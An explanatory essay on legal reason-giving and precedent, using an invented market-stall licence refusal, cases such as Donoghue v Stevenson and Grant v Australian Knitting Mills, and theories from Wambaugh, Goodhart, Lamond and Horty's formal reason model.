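# Duties to give reasons in courts and agencies as a model for contestable judgment

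## What is a duty to give reasons, and why does it matter where no rule settles the case?

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation on a decision-maker to state the considerations on which a decision is based. Judges in common-law countries, where past rulings are a source of law, usually owe this duty to the parties in a case. Ministers, councils, tribunals and licensing officers owe it in many situations but not all, depending on the statute they act under and what is at stake for the person affected. An official can comply with the duty and still decide badly, but other people can then see the grounds for the decision and challenge them.

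Australian judges first insisted on reasons because a losing party could hardly appeal without them, and later came to treat reasons as a normal part of judging, whether or not anyone could appeal (Beck 2017, *The Constitutional Duty to Give Reasons for Judicial Decisions*). The duty to give reasons matters most where a legislature has given the decision-maker a broad term to apply without a formula for applying it.

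### The market-stall licence

In an invented case, a town's licensing officer grants market-stall licences to "suitable" applicants under a statute that contains nothing more on the subject. Rosa applies for a licence to sell hot food, and the officer refuses.

Under the *Local Government (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1982*, which covers street trading in England and Wales, a council may turn down an applicant as unsuitable because of a criminal conviction "or for any other reason". The Act also bars anyone under 17 from holding a licence. This bar is a rule, meaning a general instruction that attaches a fixed result to stated conditions, so the council only has to check the applicant's age to apply it. A code is a body of such rules meant to cover a whole field.

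Unlike the age limit, "suitable" requires judgment. Rosa's food-hygiene record surely bears on it, and so does any history of leaving rubbish in the street. But it isn't settled how bad or how recent a record must be to justify refusal, or how far a good reference makes up for it. The officer could adopt a rule of thumb, such as refusing anyone who lost a licence in the past five years. Then someone applies who lost hers because she was in hospital when the fees fell due. The officer can add an exception for hospital stays, but another case will come up that the rule doesn't fit. The officer lacks a covering principle, a general rule from which the verdict in a case would follow once someone knows the facts.

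The law still limits the officer's choice. The Government Legal Department's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the British government's handbook on public law for civil servants, distinguishes a duty, which an official must carry out, from a power, which leaves the official a choice (lawyers call this discretion). Even a power with no stated limits has implied ones. The official must use it reasonably and for the purpose Parliament intended, consider relevant factors, and ignore irrelevant ones.

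Within those limits there may be several acceptable answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* calls a dispute "legally indeterminate" when the opposing considerations are equal or cannot be rationally ranked, so that more than one outcome would be free of error. Even if Rosa shows that granting her a licence would have been sensible, and the officer agrees, the refusal can still stand because it may also have been acceptable. If all she has is a form with "unsuitable" written on it, she doesn't know what to dispute.

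Moral particularism is the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* contrasts it with generalism, the view that sound judgment does depend on them. If particularists are right, an officer could judge Rosa's case well without a general principle that covers it, and the legal practice of giving reasons would be useful to study as a working method for holding such an officer to account.

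### Justifying a decision and explaining it

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against a decision. A justification is a set of reasons that someone offers to show that the decision was proper. An explanation is an account of what actually caused the decision. If the officer's brother-in-law runs the only other hot-food stall in the market, that might fully explain the refusal, but it would not justify it.

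The consideration that in fact moved the decider, stated or not, is the operative reason. A duty to give reasons is a demand for justification and explanation together: the officer has to put forward grounds good enough to support the refusal, and they have to be the grounds on which the officer acted. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, set out what Australian administrative law expects in a formal statement of reasons. The decider should record findings on the material questions of fact, the evidence behind those findings, and the reasons for the decision. (The three are computer scientists, who studied that system as a pattern for appeals against algorithmic decisions.)

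### Appeal and judicial review

Rosa also needs somewhere to take her complaint. Appeals vary, but on a full appeal a second decision-maker can reconsider the case and replace the original decision. Judicial review is narrower, because the court checks whether a public body decided lawfully and does not decide the matter again.

Under the 1982 Act, a council that proposes to refuse a licence must first notify the applicant of its grounds, and the applicant then has seven days to ask for a chance to respond. After a refusal, the applicant has 21 days to bring a full appeal to the magistrates' court, but only if every ground in the notice concerned the applicant's own conduct or character, such as unsuitability or unpaid fees. The court may make whatever order it thinks fit. A trader refused a licence because the street is too crowded cannot use this appeal. The ground that the council states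 therefore affects both where the trader can challenge a refusal and what the trader can argue.

A dispute over market stalls shows how written reasons help a court review a decision. In January 2014 police raided Birmingham's Bull Ring open market, looking for people working illegally. The council then terminated the licences of two fruit-and-vegetable traders, who said they had each paid £35,000 for the goodwill of their stalls. A council director, Jacqui Kennedy, heard their internal appeal. Her decision letter listed seven matters that struck her as unusual, accepted that she had no proof of any of them, and ended the licences anyway. In *Aryubi v Birmingham City Council* (2015), the High Court quashed her decision because she had never made a finding on whether the traders employed illegal workers, which was the whole complaint against them. Their barrister asked the judge to decide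 the case in their favour, but he sent it back because finding the facts was the council's job. If Kennedy had written only "appeal dismissed", the judge would have been far less likely to spot the missing finding.

Contestability is the degree to which an affected person can challenge a decision on identifiable grounds before someone able to change it. Both the grounds and the reviewer are necessary. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 245 of whom had not appealed when a platform acted against their content. Some didn't know how to appeal, and others expected no reply. A clear explanation of the decision would have done little to help them.

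### What reasons are for

Judges have drawn up many heavily overlapping lists of the purposes of giving reasons. Most of these purposes fall into four groups: explaining the decision to the losing party, letting a reviewer check it, disciplining the decision-maker, and guiding later cases.

Telling the losing party why it lost is partly a matter of respect and partly a practical matter. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, as quoted by the Legal Action Group, the English Court of Appeal held that fairness requires the parties, especially the loser, to know why they won or lost. Without reasons, the loser can't tell whether the court misunderstood the law, or therefore whether an appeal is worth bringing. For that reason, the New Law Journal notes, a lack of reasons may itself be a ground of appeal. Judges also hope that reasons make defeat easier to accept. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019),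 the Supreme Court of Canada repeated an earlier remark that people may be more likely to feel fairly treated if they get reasons. That may be true, but reasons can reassure people without being sound.

The Ombudsman Western Australia's *Giving reasons for decisions* (2009) advises officials that outside reviewers can better assess whether a decision was lawful and based on relevant considerations when they can read the reasons for it.

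The duty to give reasons is supposed to discipline deciders even before anyone else reads those reasons. The Court of Appeal said that having to give reasons "concentrates the mind", and the Canadian judges likewise thought that careful drafting can alert deciders to gaps in their thinking. But judges' confidence is weak evidence for this psychological claim. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, more carefully present deeper deliberation and closer adherence to the law as effects that people *expect* from written reasons, and they cite several studies that have tested whether giving reasons makes judges less prone to bias.

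The last purpose is to guide people other than Rosa. In a 1987 judgment that Beck treats as an important account of the subject, the Australian judge Michael McHugh observed that reasons let people work out how like cases will probably be decided. Where there is no code and the statute's only standard is "suitable", a file of old decision letters may be the nearest thing to published guidance for the next applicant and the next officer.

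### Six ways to challenge the refusal

Now suppose that the officer writes Rosa a proper letter. The officer explains that another town revoked her licence in 2022 because she left food waste in the street, that she has lived here for only eight months, and that hot-food stalls are hard to keep clean. The officer concludes that she is not a suitable person to hold a licence.

Rosa's application had included six years of clean hygiene inspections and a signed contract for daily waste collection, with a paragraph arguing that the contract removed any worry about rubbish. She can compare the letter with her file and raise up to six kinds of challenge.

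The letter may state a false fact. If no town ever revoked her licence and the officer confused her with a trader of a similar name, one document from the other town would prove the mistake. Without the letter, she would not have known to ask for it. Reviewing courts are reluctant to reweigh evidence, but the Supreme Court of Canada has accepted that a decision may fail if the decision-maker fundamentally misunderstood the evidence.

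*Irrelevant feature.* Eight months' residence has no bearing on whether someone can run a clean stall. The Welsh Government's guide to public decision-making, *Making good decisions* (2021), places relevant and irrelevant considerations under illegality, one of the main headings of judicial review. Philosophers disagree about whether calling a feature irrelevant commits the speaker to a general rule about it, but Rosa can make the objection before that question is settled.

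*Ignored feature.* The officer never mentions the six years of inspections. This complaint is hard to prove, because the officer may have read the reports and given them little weight. Canadian courts do not set a decision aside merely because the reasons omit a detail the judge would have liked to see. Rosa has to show that the inspections were important enough that a careful officer would have addressed them.

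*Conflict with an earlier decision.* Last spring the same officer licensed a man with a worse record on waste than the one in Rosa's letter. The officer can reply that the two applicants differ, but must then say how. Under *Vavilov*, an agency bears the burden of explaining a departure from longstanding practice or established internal decisions, so a single inconsistent licence may not help Rosa much, and ten would help her more.

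*Unanswered argument.* Rosa argued that the collection contract solved the rubbish problem. An officer could mention the contract without ever responding to that argument. No court expects a reply to every argument, but the Canadian judges said that when a decider fails to grapple with a central one, a court may doubt whether the decider was really paying attention.

Here Rosa claims that *the stated reason was not the operative one*. She says the waste had nothing to do with the refusal. Existing stallholders complained that she would undercut their prices, and the officer refused her to keep the peace. If she is right, the waste is a pretext, a stated reason that hides the operative one. Reading the letter more closely won't help her much, because an officer with something to hide will have taken care to make it convincing. She needs evidence from outside the letter, such as an email, a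 witness, or a pattern across many refusals.

An honest letter can also leave unclear which reason led to the decision. In the Birmingham case, other traders really had written in to complain about undercutting. Both sides agreed that Kennedy was right to disregard those complaints, but they disagreed about why she had ended the licences. The traders' barrister said it was because the traders had failed to register their staff. The council's barrister called her reference to registration a throwaway remark and said that she had, in effect, found illegal working. The judge read her letter, accepted neither account and concluded that Kennedy had acted on mere concerns.

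To bring any of these challenges, Rosa only has to find a fault in the grounds the officer gave. She does not have to define "suitable" or prove that the officer was bound to say yes. Success on judicial review is often provisional, however, because the case normally goes back and the officer may refuse her again on better grounds. Under *Vavilov*, though, the court cannot uphold the first refusal by supplying better reasons on the officer's behalf.

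### How a court's duty differs from an agency's

Courts generally owe a stronger duty to give reasons than agencies do. In Australia, as Beck recounts, the High Court held in 1986 that judges have a common-law duty to give reasons and administrators do not. In 2011 it treated reason-giving as one of the defining characteristics of a court. Where agencies do owe reasons, judges make allowances in reading them. Licensing officers, for example, are seldom lawyers, and the Supreme Court of Canada warned reviewing courts not to expect "administrative justice" to look like judicial justice.

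Unlike the officer's letter, a court's reasons can also bind people in later cases. Most judgments settle disputed facts and bind only the parties. But when a court has to resolve a disputed point of law, the part of its reasoning that lawyers call the ratio decidendi becomes part of the law. If a judge reviewing Rosa's refusal rules on what "suitable" can mean, lower courts must apply that ruling to traders who had no say in her case, even if the judges there think it is wrong.

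## How does a court find the binding part of an earlier decision?

Judges rarely mark the binding part of their own judgments, called the *ratio decidendi*. Later lawyers have to work it out, and they often disagree, because a judge may write thirty pages about a dispute when only one or two sentences of law decided it. The standard example is *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a Scottish case about a snail in a bottle that went to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court for civil cases. Judges later built much of the modern law of negligence on that decision.

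### The parts of a judgment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides a typical common-law judgment into five parts: the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling on that issue, and the outcome.

According to Mrs Donoghue, a friend bought her ice cream and a bottle of ginger beer at a café in Paisley one evening in August 1928. The bottle was dark and opaque, with a metal cap. She said she had already drunk some when her friend poured out the rest and a decomposing snail floated into the tumbler, and that she then fell ill. She sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for £500. She had no contract to sue on, since her friend had paid for the drink.

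Stevenson's lawyers answered that she had no claim even if all of this was true. The issue was therefore the purely legal question of whether a manufacturer owes a duty of care to a consumer who has no contract with him. In their reasoning, the judges in the House of Lords discussed a century of cases about guns, lamps, mail coaches and hairwash. Their ruling, by three to two, was that Stevenson did owe her a duty on the facts she alleged. The outcome was only that Mrs Donoghue could present her evidence. She never did, and no court ever found that there was a snail, because Stevenson died and his executors settled for a sum that the Insurance Institute of London's *Donoghue v Stevenson* puts at either £100 or £500.

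A court finds the binding part of an earlier decision, called the ratio, by reading the ruling together with the facts and the reasoning. In *Precedent in English Law*, a lecture from his time as a judge of the UK Supreme Court, Leggatt (2024) quotes the definition in the leading English textbook, by Rupert Cross and Jim Harris. They define the ratio as a rule of law that the judge expressly or impliedly treated as a necessary step towards the conclusion. Any other remark about the law is an obiter dictum, Latin for something said by the way. A later court may find such a remark persuasive but does not have to follow it.

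### Following, distinguishing and overruling

Whether a ratio binds a particular judge depends on which court decided the earlier case. LSE's *How to Read English Cases Part I* (2021), a set of slides for students at the London School of Economics, describes the hierarchy of English courts. The Court of Appeal must follow the Supreme Court and its own earlier decisions. The High Court must follow both of those courts. It usually follows other High Court judges too, but need not. County courts must follow all three. The Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions but seldom does.

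This strictness is fairly recent. In 1672 Chief Justice Vaughan thought that a judge should not follow an earlier judgment he believed was mistaken. By 1898, as Leggatt recounts, the House of Lords had declared itself bound even by its own errors, reasoning that occasional injustice was better than letting parties reargue every question. It gave up that rule in 1966.

A court *follows* a precedent when it applies the ratio to a new case. It *overrules* a precedent when it declares the earlier decision wrong, so that it no longer binds anyone. Only certain courts can overrule a precedent, and a lower court can never overrule a higher one. But any court can *distinguish* a precedent by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies another result. The precedent then remains binding in other cases.

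The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two formal limits on distinguishing. The new ruling must keep every condition in the old ratio, though it may add more, and it must still support the result of the old case. Suppose someone sees the snail, drinks the ginger beer anyway and sues. A judge could dismiss the claim by adding the condition that the defect be hidden from the consumer. The amended ruling meets both limits because it keeps the old conditions and Mrs Donoghue would still win under it.

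Within these limits, a determined judge can still read an earlier decision very narrowly. In 1959, Lord Denning was sitting in the House of Lords, which was still bound by its own decisions, and he disliked an earlier ruling about a paint shop. He said the ruling might bind the House in a case about another such paint shop, but not in any other case.

### Wambaugh's reversal test

In the 1890s the American law professor Eugene Wambaugh proposed a way to separate ratio from dictum. A reader takes the proposition of law that they think the case established, reverses its meaning, and asks whether the judges could have reached the same outcome if they had believed the reversed version. If they could, the proposition was unnecessary to the decision and cannot be the ratio. Vaughan had expressed much the same idea two centuries earlier, when he denied any authority to an opinion if the judgment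 "might have been as well given" with the contrary opinion.

The test works well for excluding asides. Lord Macmillan, one of the majority in Donoghue, remarked that a manufacturer's responsibility might as a general rule end when his control of the product ends. Mrs Donoghue would still win if that remark were reversed, because Macmillan thought Stevenson's control lasted until someone opened the bottle.

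The test fails when a judge gives two grounds and either would have been enough. In *Mullen v Barr* (1929), Scottish judges heard a claim about a dead mouse in ginger beer, and the manufacturer won. Two of the judges, Lord Ormidale and Lord Anderson, held that the manufacturer owed the consumer no duty, and added that in any case nobody had proved carelessness. If we reverse their view on either ground, the manufacturer still wins on the other. Neither ground therefore passes the test, and their opinions have no ratio.

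This difficulty affected Mrs Donoghue's claim, which the same court dismissed in 1930 by following *Mullen* on duty. Lord Hunter dissented because he thought the actual ground of *Mullen* was the failure to prove carelessness. His view was reasonable, since a third judge had decided *Mullen* on that ground alone. English courts usually treat both grounds of such a decision as binding, which is workable but differs from the answer Wambaugh's test gives.

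### Goodhart's material facts

Arthur Goodhart, an American-born jurist, took another approach in 1930. He doubted that the rule a judge announces is necessarily the ratio, since judges often state rules too widely or too narrowly, and some state none. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a dispute over a cargo of cotton, the whole judgment was one sentence in the defendants' favour, so it contains no rule to which Wambaugh's reversal test could be applied. Lawyers have argued about the effect of the case ever since.

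Lücke (1989), in *Ratio Decidendi*, sets out Goodhart's alternative, in which the principle of a case consists of the facts that the judge treated as material and the decision that the judge based on them. In *Hambrook v Stokes* (1925), a woman died of shock after seeing a road accident that endangered her child, and her husband recovered damages from the careless defendant. For Goodhart, whether the family of an unrelated bystander could also recover depended on whether the judge had treated the fact that she was the child's mother as material.

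Goodhart's theory provoked a debate in the *Modern Law Review* between 1957 and 1959. J. L. Montrose objected that "facts" could mean two things. The snail in Mrs Donoghue's bottle was one particular snail, but a rule has to refer to a class of things, such as harmful drinks, harmful things for human consumption, or things capable of any kind of harm. A later judge cannot tell from a list of material facts which class to use. According to Lücke, Goodhart ignored this point in his reply to Montrose. A. W. B. Simpson preferred to build on the rule that the judge expressly or impliedly laid down. He described a legal rule as a set of facts joined to the legal result that ought to follow whenever they occur together. Montrose thought this description was ambiguous in the same way.

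The Australian jurist Julius Stone then took the point about classes much further. Samek's *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial Process and the Ratio Decidendi* quotes him as saying that a report containing nine facts may support a rival ratio for every combination of those facts. That makes 511 possibilities, or more than 262,000 if each fact can also be described at three levels of generality. Most would be too silly for any court to consider, but Stone's point was that logic alone doesn't eliminate them.

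Goodhart's account runs into difficulty even when the judge has been explicit, as in *Barwick v English Joint Stock Bank* (1867). An employee had cheated a customer to benefit the bank, and Mr Justice Willes said that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work and for the employer's benefit. He plainly treated the benefit as material. Yet in 1912 the House of Lords held an employer liable for an employee who had cheated a client for his own gain. Lücke explains that the benefit helped to *justify* holding the bank liable but was not a condition of liability in every later case. Goodhart's word "material" doesn't distinguish a fact that helps justify liability from one that liability requires.

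Lücke proposes dropping the search for a general rule and comparing cases directly. A precedent binds a lower court when the new case is factually similar and is at least as strong a case for the same result. If a court had already compensated a bystander's family, a mother's family would have to succeed as well. But *Hambrook*, which concerned a mother, would not compel a court to compensate a bystander's family. This approach explains much of what judges do, although someone still has to decide which case is stronger. Later theorists have tried to make that comparison exact, some by treating a precedent as a ranking of reasons.

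### How wide is the ratio of Donoghue?

The legal scholar R. F. V. Heuston, as the Insurance Institute of London quotes him, jokingly gave the case its narrowest reading, a duty not to sell Scottish women opaque ginger-beer bottles with dead snails in them. The judgments can seriously be read in at least three wider ways.

| Possible ratio | A poisoned loaf | Contaminated underwear | A badly built house |
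|---|---|---|---|
| Ginger beer, opaque bottles and snails (Heuston's joke) | No | No | No |
| Food and drink made for the public to consume as issued (Lord Macmillan) | Yes | No | No |
| Products meant to reach the consumer unchanged, with no reasonable chance of inspection on the way (Lord Atkin) | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Anything likely to injure people if someone makes it carelessly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

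The best-known passage supports the widest version. Lord Atkin wrote that people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to their neighbours, meaning anyone so closely and directly affected by their actions that they ought to have that person in mind. But he also warned judges against stating the law more widely than a case requires, and said that in this field "the actual decision alone should carry authority". At the end of his speech, he told his colleagues that if they agreed with him, they would be affirming the narrower proposition about manufacturers.

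Lord Thankerton, the third judge in the majority, agreed with Atkin but stressed that Stevenson had deliberately prevented anyone from interfering with the bottle before it reached the consumer. The three therefore clearly agreed only about food or drink in a closed container that nobody could examine on the way. The dissenters read the claim as widely as they could in order to defeat it. Lord Buckmaster asked, "If one step, why not fifty?" and argued that any such duty would have to cover every manufactured article and even houses.

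Neither test settles how broad the binding rule is. Under Goodhart's test, the snail is obviously immaterial and the absence of any chance to inspect is material, but it remains unclear whether the ginger beer counts as a drink or, more broadly, as a product. The result of Wambaugh's test depends on how one reverses the neighbour principle. If nobody ever owes a duty to a neighbour, Mrs Donoghue loses, so the principle looks necessary. If people do not *always* owe one, she can still win under a special rule for manufacturers, so the principle looks like a dictum.

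### Grant's underpants

Part of the answer came from an Australian case. In June 1931 a doctor in Adelaide named Grant bought two pairs of woollen underpants and two singlets. His ankles began to itch the first day he wore them. He developed severe dermatitis that kept him in bed for seventeen weeks, and at times his doctor feared he would die. The trial judge found that the manufacturer had carelessly left irritating sulphites in the wool, and awarded Grant £2,450. The High Court of Australia reversed that judgment, and Grant appealed to the Privy Council in London, then the final court for Australian appeals.

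In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills Limited* (1935), the Privy Council restored the award. The judges accepted that they should follow Donoghue, so they had to decide what its principle was, and they adopted Atkin's proposition about manufacturers. The manufacturer's lawyers tried to distinguish Donoghue in two ways. One was that Mrs Donoghue had swallowed the ginger beer, whereas Grant had worn the underpants. The judges saw no logical difference between a harmful thing taken internally and one applied to the skin.

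The other distinction was better. Stevenson had sealed his bottles, but the underwear left the factory in paper packets that a shopkeeper would open, so someone might have tampered with it. The Privy Council replied that the goods only had to reach the consumer with the same defect they had when they left the manufacturer. A seal makes that easier to prove, but it had never been essential, and nobody doubted that the underwear had the same defect when it left the factory.

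After *Grant*, a lawyer could no longer sensibly confine *Donoghue* to food or sealed containers. But the court declined to fix "the precise limits of the principle". When the manufacturer's counsel asked about a foundry that carelessly cast a ship's rudder, which broke years later and wrecked a liner, the judges said such a case would raise many other considerations.

### Why no form of words binds

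Unlike a statute, a ratio has no official text. Leggatt compares the English statute requiring two witnesses to sign a will, which anyone can look up, with the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*. In that case, from the 1860s, a landowner had to pay for damage when water escaped from his reservoir and flooded a mine. Lawyers have argued ever since about which activities and kinds of injury the rule covers, and quoting the original judgment doesn't settle the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against exaggerating the contrast, since courts have to interpret statutes too. For statutes, though, they have elaborate conventions for doing so.

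A judge who writes a judgment does not control what it will stand for. Hunt's *Reason and Precedent in the Law* describes a 1916 New York case in which a driver sued Buick after a defective wheel collapsed. New York courts had allowed people to sue manufacturers they had no contract with if the product was inherently dangerous, such as mislabelled poison, and had later allowed claims over a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of carbonated water. Judge Benjamin Cardozo looked at the facts and results of those cases. He reasoned that scaffolds, urns and bottled water are not destructive by nature, so the rule must now cover anything that is dangerous when carelessly made. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett looked at the wording instead and dissented, because the judge in the scaffold case had evidently regarded a scaffold as inherently dangerous. Bartlett had written the carbonated-water judgment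 himself, but Cardozo's majority used it to support the rule he rejected.

This looseness both helps and hurts people who challenge official decisions. Suppose that, before Rosa applied for her licence in the market-stall example, the High Court had upheld a refusal to a trader who had lost another licence a month earlier for pouring fat down a drain. The judge wrote that "a trader who has lost a licence over waste is not suitable". If Parliament had enacted that sentence, Rosa's 2022 revocation would probably finish her case. Because a judge wrote it, she can argue, without needing a higher court to overrule the decision, that the court had to decide only about a recent revocation and that a trader with years of clean inspections and a waste-collection contract is in a different position.

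The council can use the same methods on any precedent that favours her. She cannot simply rely on a sentence in a law report. She will probably need a lawyer to tell her what the case stands for, and the judge may still disagree. The uncertainty has limits, though. The judges in *Grant* disagreed with counsel about how far *Donoghue* extended, but no one doubted that a manufacturer of sealed drinks had to take care. Samek's 1964 view that the idea of a binding ratio is a mistake, because nobody can obey a command without knowing what it covers, therefore overstates the uncertainty.

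### Leggatt's account of how decisions make law

Leggatt agrees with Jeremy Bentham and John Austin that judges change the law, but denies that they do it by legislating. Many lawyers assume that judges make rules much as Parliament does, one case at a time. Leggatt calls this the rule theory of precedent and traces it to Bentham and Austin, who attacked the older idea that judges merely declare existing law.

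One of his objections is that judges, unlike legislators, do not choose binding words. Another is that if a ratio were an enacted rule, a lower court that distinguished it would be amending a higher court's rule, and it is hard to see why a legal system would give lower courts that power. He also takes up Bentham's complaint that judge-made rules apply to events that have already happened. Bentham compared this to training a dog by waiting until it misbehaves and then beating it.

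Leggatt says judges change the law by interpreting it. A court that settles the meaning of an unclear statute changes how people must behave, even though it cannot amend the statute. Courts treat past cases similarly, looking for the principles that justify them, and the law changes because later courts must generally treat the new interpretation as correct. This account fits *Grant* well, since the Privy Council asked what Donoghue had decided and never claimed to be extending it. It does less to answer Bentham, because Stevenson bottled his ginger beer in 1928 and learned in 1932 what duty he had owed. Calling the decision an interpretation would not have given him earlier warning.

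Leggatt does not claim that his view has prevailed. He thinks English lawyers treat precedents partly as edicts, attending to what the judge said, and partly as examples, attending to what the judge did, usually without noticing that the two can conflict. Since joining the Supreme Court, he has become more aware of how often barristers treat a snippet of a judgment like a section of a statute, and he thinks the habit may be growing. He suspects this is partly due to shorter oral hearings and the court's preference for a single majority judgment, which is clearer to read but easier to mistake for legislation.

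## Does a precedent bind as a rule or as a ranking of reasons?

*Ratio* is Latin for reason, and as Leggatt points out, a reason need not be a rule. Some opponents of the rule theory think that a court decides which reasons outweigh others, and that later courts must respect this ranking. The philosopher John Horty has defined several versions of both views exactly, so we can check where they disagree. *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty 2025) begins with an argument about bedtime.

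Jack and Jo have two children, nine-year-old Emma and twelve-year-old Max. The parents have agreed to treat each other's decisions about the children as precedents. One night Emma asks Jo whether she can stay up and watch TV. She has done her chores and her homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo says yes, because Emma is now nine. The next day Max asks Jack the same thing. Max has done his chores and left some of his dinner, as Emma did, but he has not done his homework. Jack refuses because of the homework. Max complains that Jo has already decided that children of nine or over can stay up.

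### Rules without exceptions

On the strictest view, Max is right. Jo's decision created a rule that children aged nine or over can stay up and watch TV, and Max is over nine. The American law professors Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin have defended this view, which Horty calls the serious rule model. Under this model, a later court must apply the earlier rule to every case that fits its terms, unless it has the authority to overrule the rule and does so. Jack could therefore refuse to apply Jo's rule only by declaring it wrong.

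This seems harsh, since unfinished homework is a good reason to send a twelve-year-old to bed and Jo had no occasion to consider it. But *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, an article on precedent in the US Supreme Court, argues that a system of precedent matters when it makes deciders ignore even relevant differences, for the sake of stability, predictability and control over the deciders. A court that only had to treat truly similar cases alike would hardly need a doctrine of precedent.

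The strict view fails as a description of the common law, however, because every court can distinguish a precedent and courts routinely do so. Alexander and Sherwin's model is more plausible as an account of what judges would have to give up to get the full benefits of rules.

### Rules that later courts may narrow

Most theorists therefore accept that later courts can alter the rule. The American scholar Edward Levi, who traced the cases on inherently dangerous goods, thought that common-law rules change as judges apply them. On this view, Jack has distinguished Emma's case. He has added a rule of his own about homework and narrowed Jo's, so that children aged nine or over can stay up unless they have failed to do their homework.

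It is hard to see how a rule constrains Jack if he can rewrite it whenever it gets in his way. A. W. B. Simpson called this a paradox, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz later drew on Simpson's work to set out the usual solution. A later court may change a rule only by adding restrictions, and the narrowed rule must still support the outcome of the earlier case. Theorists call these two formal limits on distinguishing the Raz/Simpson conditions. The second condition also protects the outcome of any other case a court has justified by the rule.

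Jack's change meets both conditions. Horty compares it with two that don't. A rule that girls can stay up would exclude Max, but it would also let a seven-year-old girl stay up, whom Jo's rule didn't cover, so it does more than add a restriction. A rule for children of nine or over who have finished their dinner is narrower than Jo's, but it no longer supports the decision about Emma.

A court presumably narrows a rule because it thinks the narrower rule is better. If courts may improve rules, Horty asks, why may they do so only under the two conditions? If Jack thinks the right age is eight, he can't lower it, because that would widen the rule. If he thinks the right age is ten, he can't raise it, because the rule would no longer cover Emma, who is nine.

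Defenders of the rule view have tried to make the power to distinguish look less odd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz suggested that a later court should make only those changes that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer suggested a presumption against distinguishing. Judges sometimes reason in these ways, but the law doesn't require them to. Lawyers also usually think that the law was open to a distinction all along, not that it changed when a court drew the distinction, and they expect a competent lawyer to have anticipated it.

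### Lamond's duty to follow or distinguish

Lamond (2005), in *Do Precedents Create Rules?*, traces the puzzle to the assumption that precedents create rules. In his view, a court decides what the balance of reasons favours on the facts before it, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. The ratio identifies the features that the court thought sufficient for the result in those circumstances. When the circumstances differ, a later court must judge for itself whether the difference matters. It must either follow the precedent or distinguish it, and both are ways of respecting the earlier decision.

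His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example. A trustee wrongly gives away property held for someone else, and the recipient pays nothing for it and doesn't know that anything is wrong. A court orders her to return it. In a later case, another innocent recipient has already used such a gift as security for a loan. The first court never weighed that fact, so the later court may decide that it outweighs the reasons for returning the property and let this recipient keep it. But the court can't rule for him on the ground that he acted in good faith, because the first recipient also did and she lost. Relying on good faith would imply that the first court had weighed the reasons wrongly, and only a court with the power to overrule it can act on that opinion.

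Lamond's account explains why judges recite so many facts that never appear in the ratio. Some are points the court considered and found too weak. On the rule view, precedents settle the law so that people can plan around it. Lamond thinks they instead give judges shared starting points to make up for fading agreement among them, without giving them power to legislate. He sets aside harder cases in which judges give two sufficient grounds, as in *Mullen v Barr*.

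Lamond's account has more trouble with a judge who thinks the precedent was wrongly decided. Such a judge could seize on any difference, for instance that the property is land and the earlier case concerned a painting, and announce that the balance favours the recipient. Lamond replies that the difference must itself strengthen the case against the earlier result. If the recipient's claim is no stronger because the property is land, the judge has to follow the precedent. Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. They would have to accept a weighing they believe is mistaken and then estimate how much a new fact adds to one side of it. Judges do attempt this, but it would be hard to show that a judge had done it dishonestly.

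### Horty's reason model

In 2011 Horty formalized Lamond's idea as the reason model, using methods that researchers in AI and law had developed for representing cases. The model needs only a few definitions.

A *factor* is a feature of a case that counts for one side or the other. In the household, being nine or over and having done one's chores count in favour of TV, while unfinished dinner and unfinished homework count against it. A *fact situation* is the set of factors present on one occasion. In Emma's, she is nine or over, has done her chores and has not finished her dinner. Her finished homework is not a factor because the parents expect it and give no credit for it.

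A *case* is a fact situation together with the court's stated reason and the outcome:

c = (X, U, s)

Here X is the fact situation, s is the side that won, and U is the set of factors the court gave as its reason. Every factor in U must be present in X and favour s. In Emma's case, U contains one factor, being nine or over, and s is the side favouring TV.

By deciding the case, the court ranks some reasons above others. Let L be all the factors in X that favour the losing side. Take any set A of factors for the winner and any set B of factors for the loser. Then:

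A outranks B in case c if and only if U ⊆ A and B ⊆ L

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set. The formula therefore means that the court's reason, alone or with further support, outranks any or all of the losing side's reasons in that case. Jo has ranked being nine above an unfinished dinner. Being nine *and* having done one's chores must then outrank an unfinished dinner too, because extra support can't weaken a reason that was already enough.

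A set of cases is *consistent* if it never ranks the same two reasons in opposite ways:

there are no A and B such that A outranks B in one case and B outranks A in another

A later court facing new facts may reach any outcome, for any reason, as long as its decision is consistent with the earlier rankings. The court does not have to agree with those rankings.

For two cases with opposite outcomes, these definitions reduce to a short check. If the old case has facts X and reason U, and the new one has facts Y and reason R, the two conflict exactly when

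U ⊆ Y and R ⊆ X

That is, both courts' reasons are fully present in both cases. The later court has therefore relied on a factor that the earlier court weighed and found too weak. In Lamond's trust example, that factor is the recipient's good faith.

### Max's appeal

Max is over nine, so Jo's reason applies in his case. His appeal therefore depends on whether Jack's reason already applied in Emma's case.

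Jack's refusal is consistent with Jo's decision because he cited unfinished homework. Emma had done hers, so Jo never weighed that factor. If Jack had instead said that Max must go to bed because he hadn't finished his dinner, the refusal would conflict with Jo's decision. Emma hadn't finished her dinner either, and Jo ranked being nine or over above that, so Max should be allowed to stay up. If Jack had cited both dinner and homework, his refusal would again be consistent, because Jo never had to weigh that combination.

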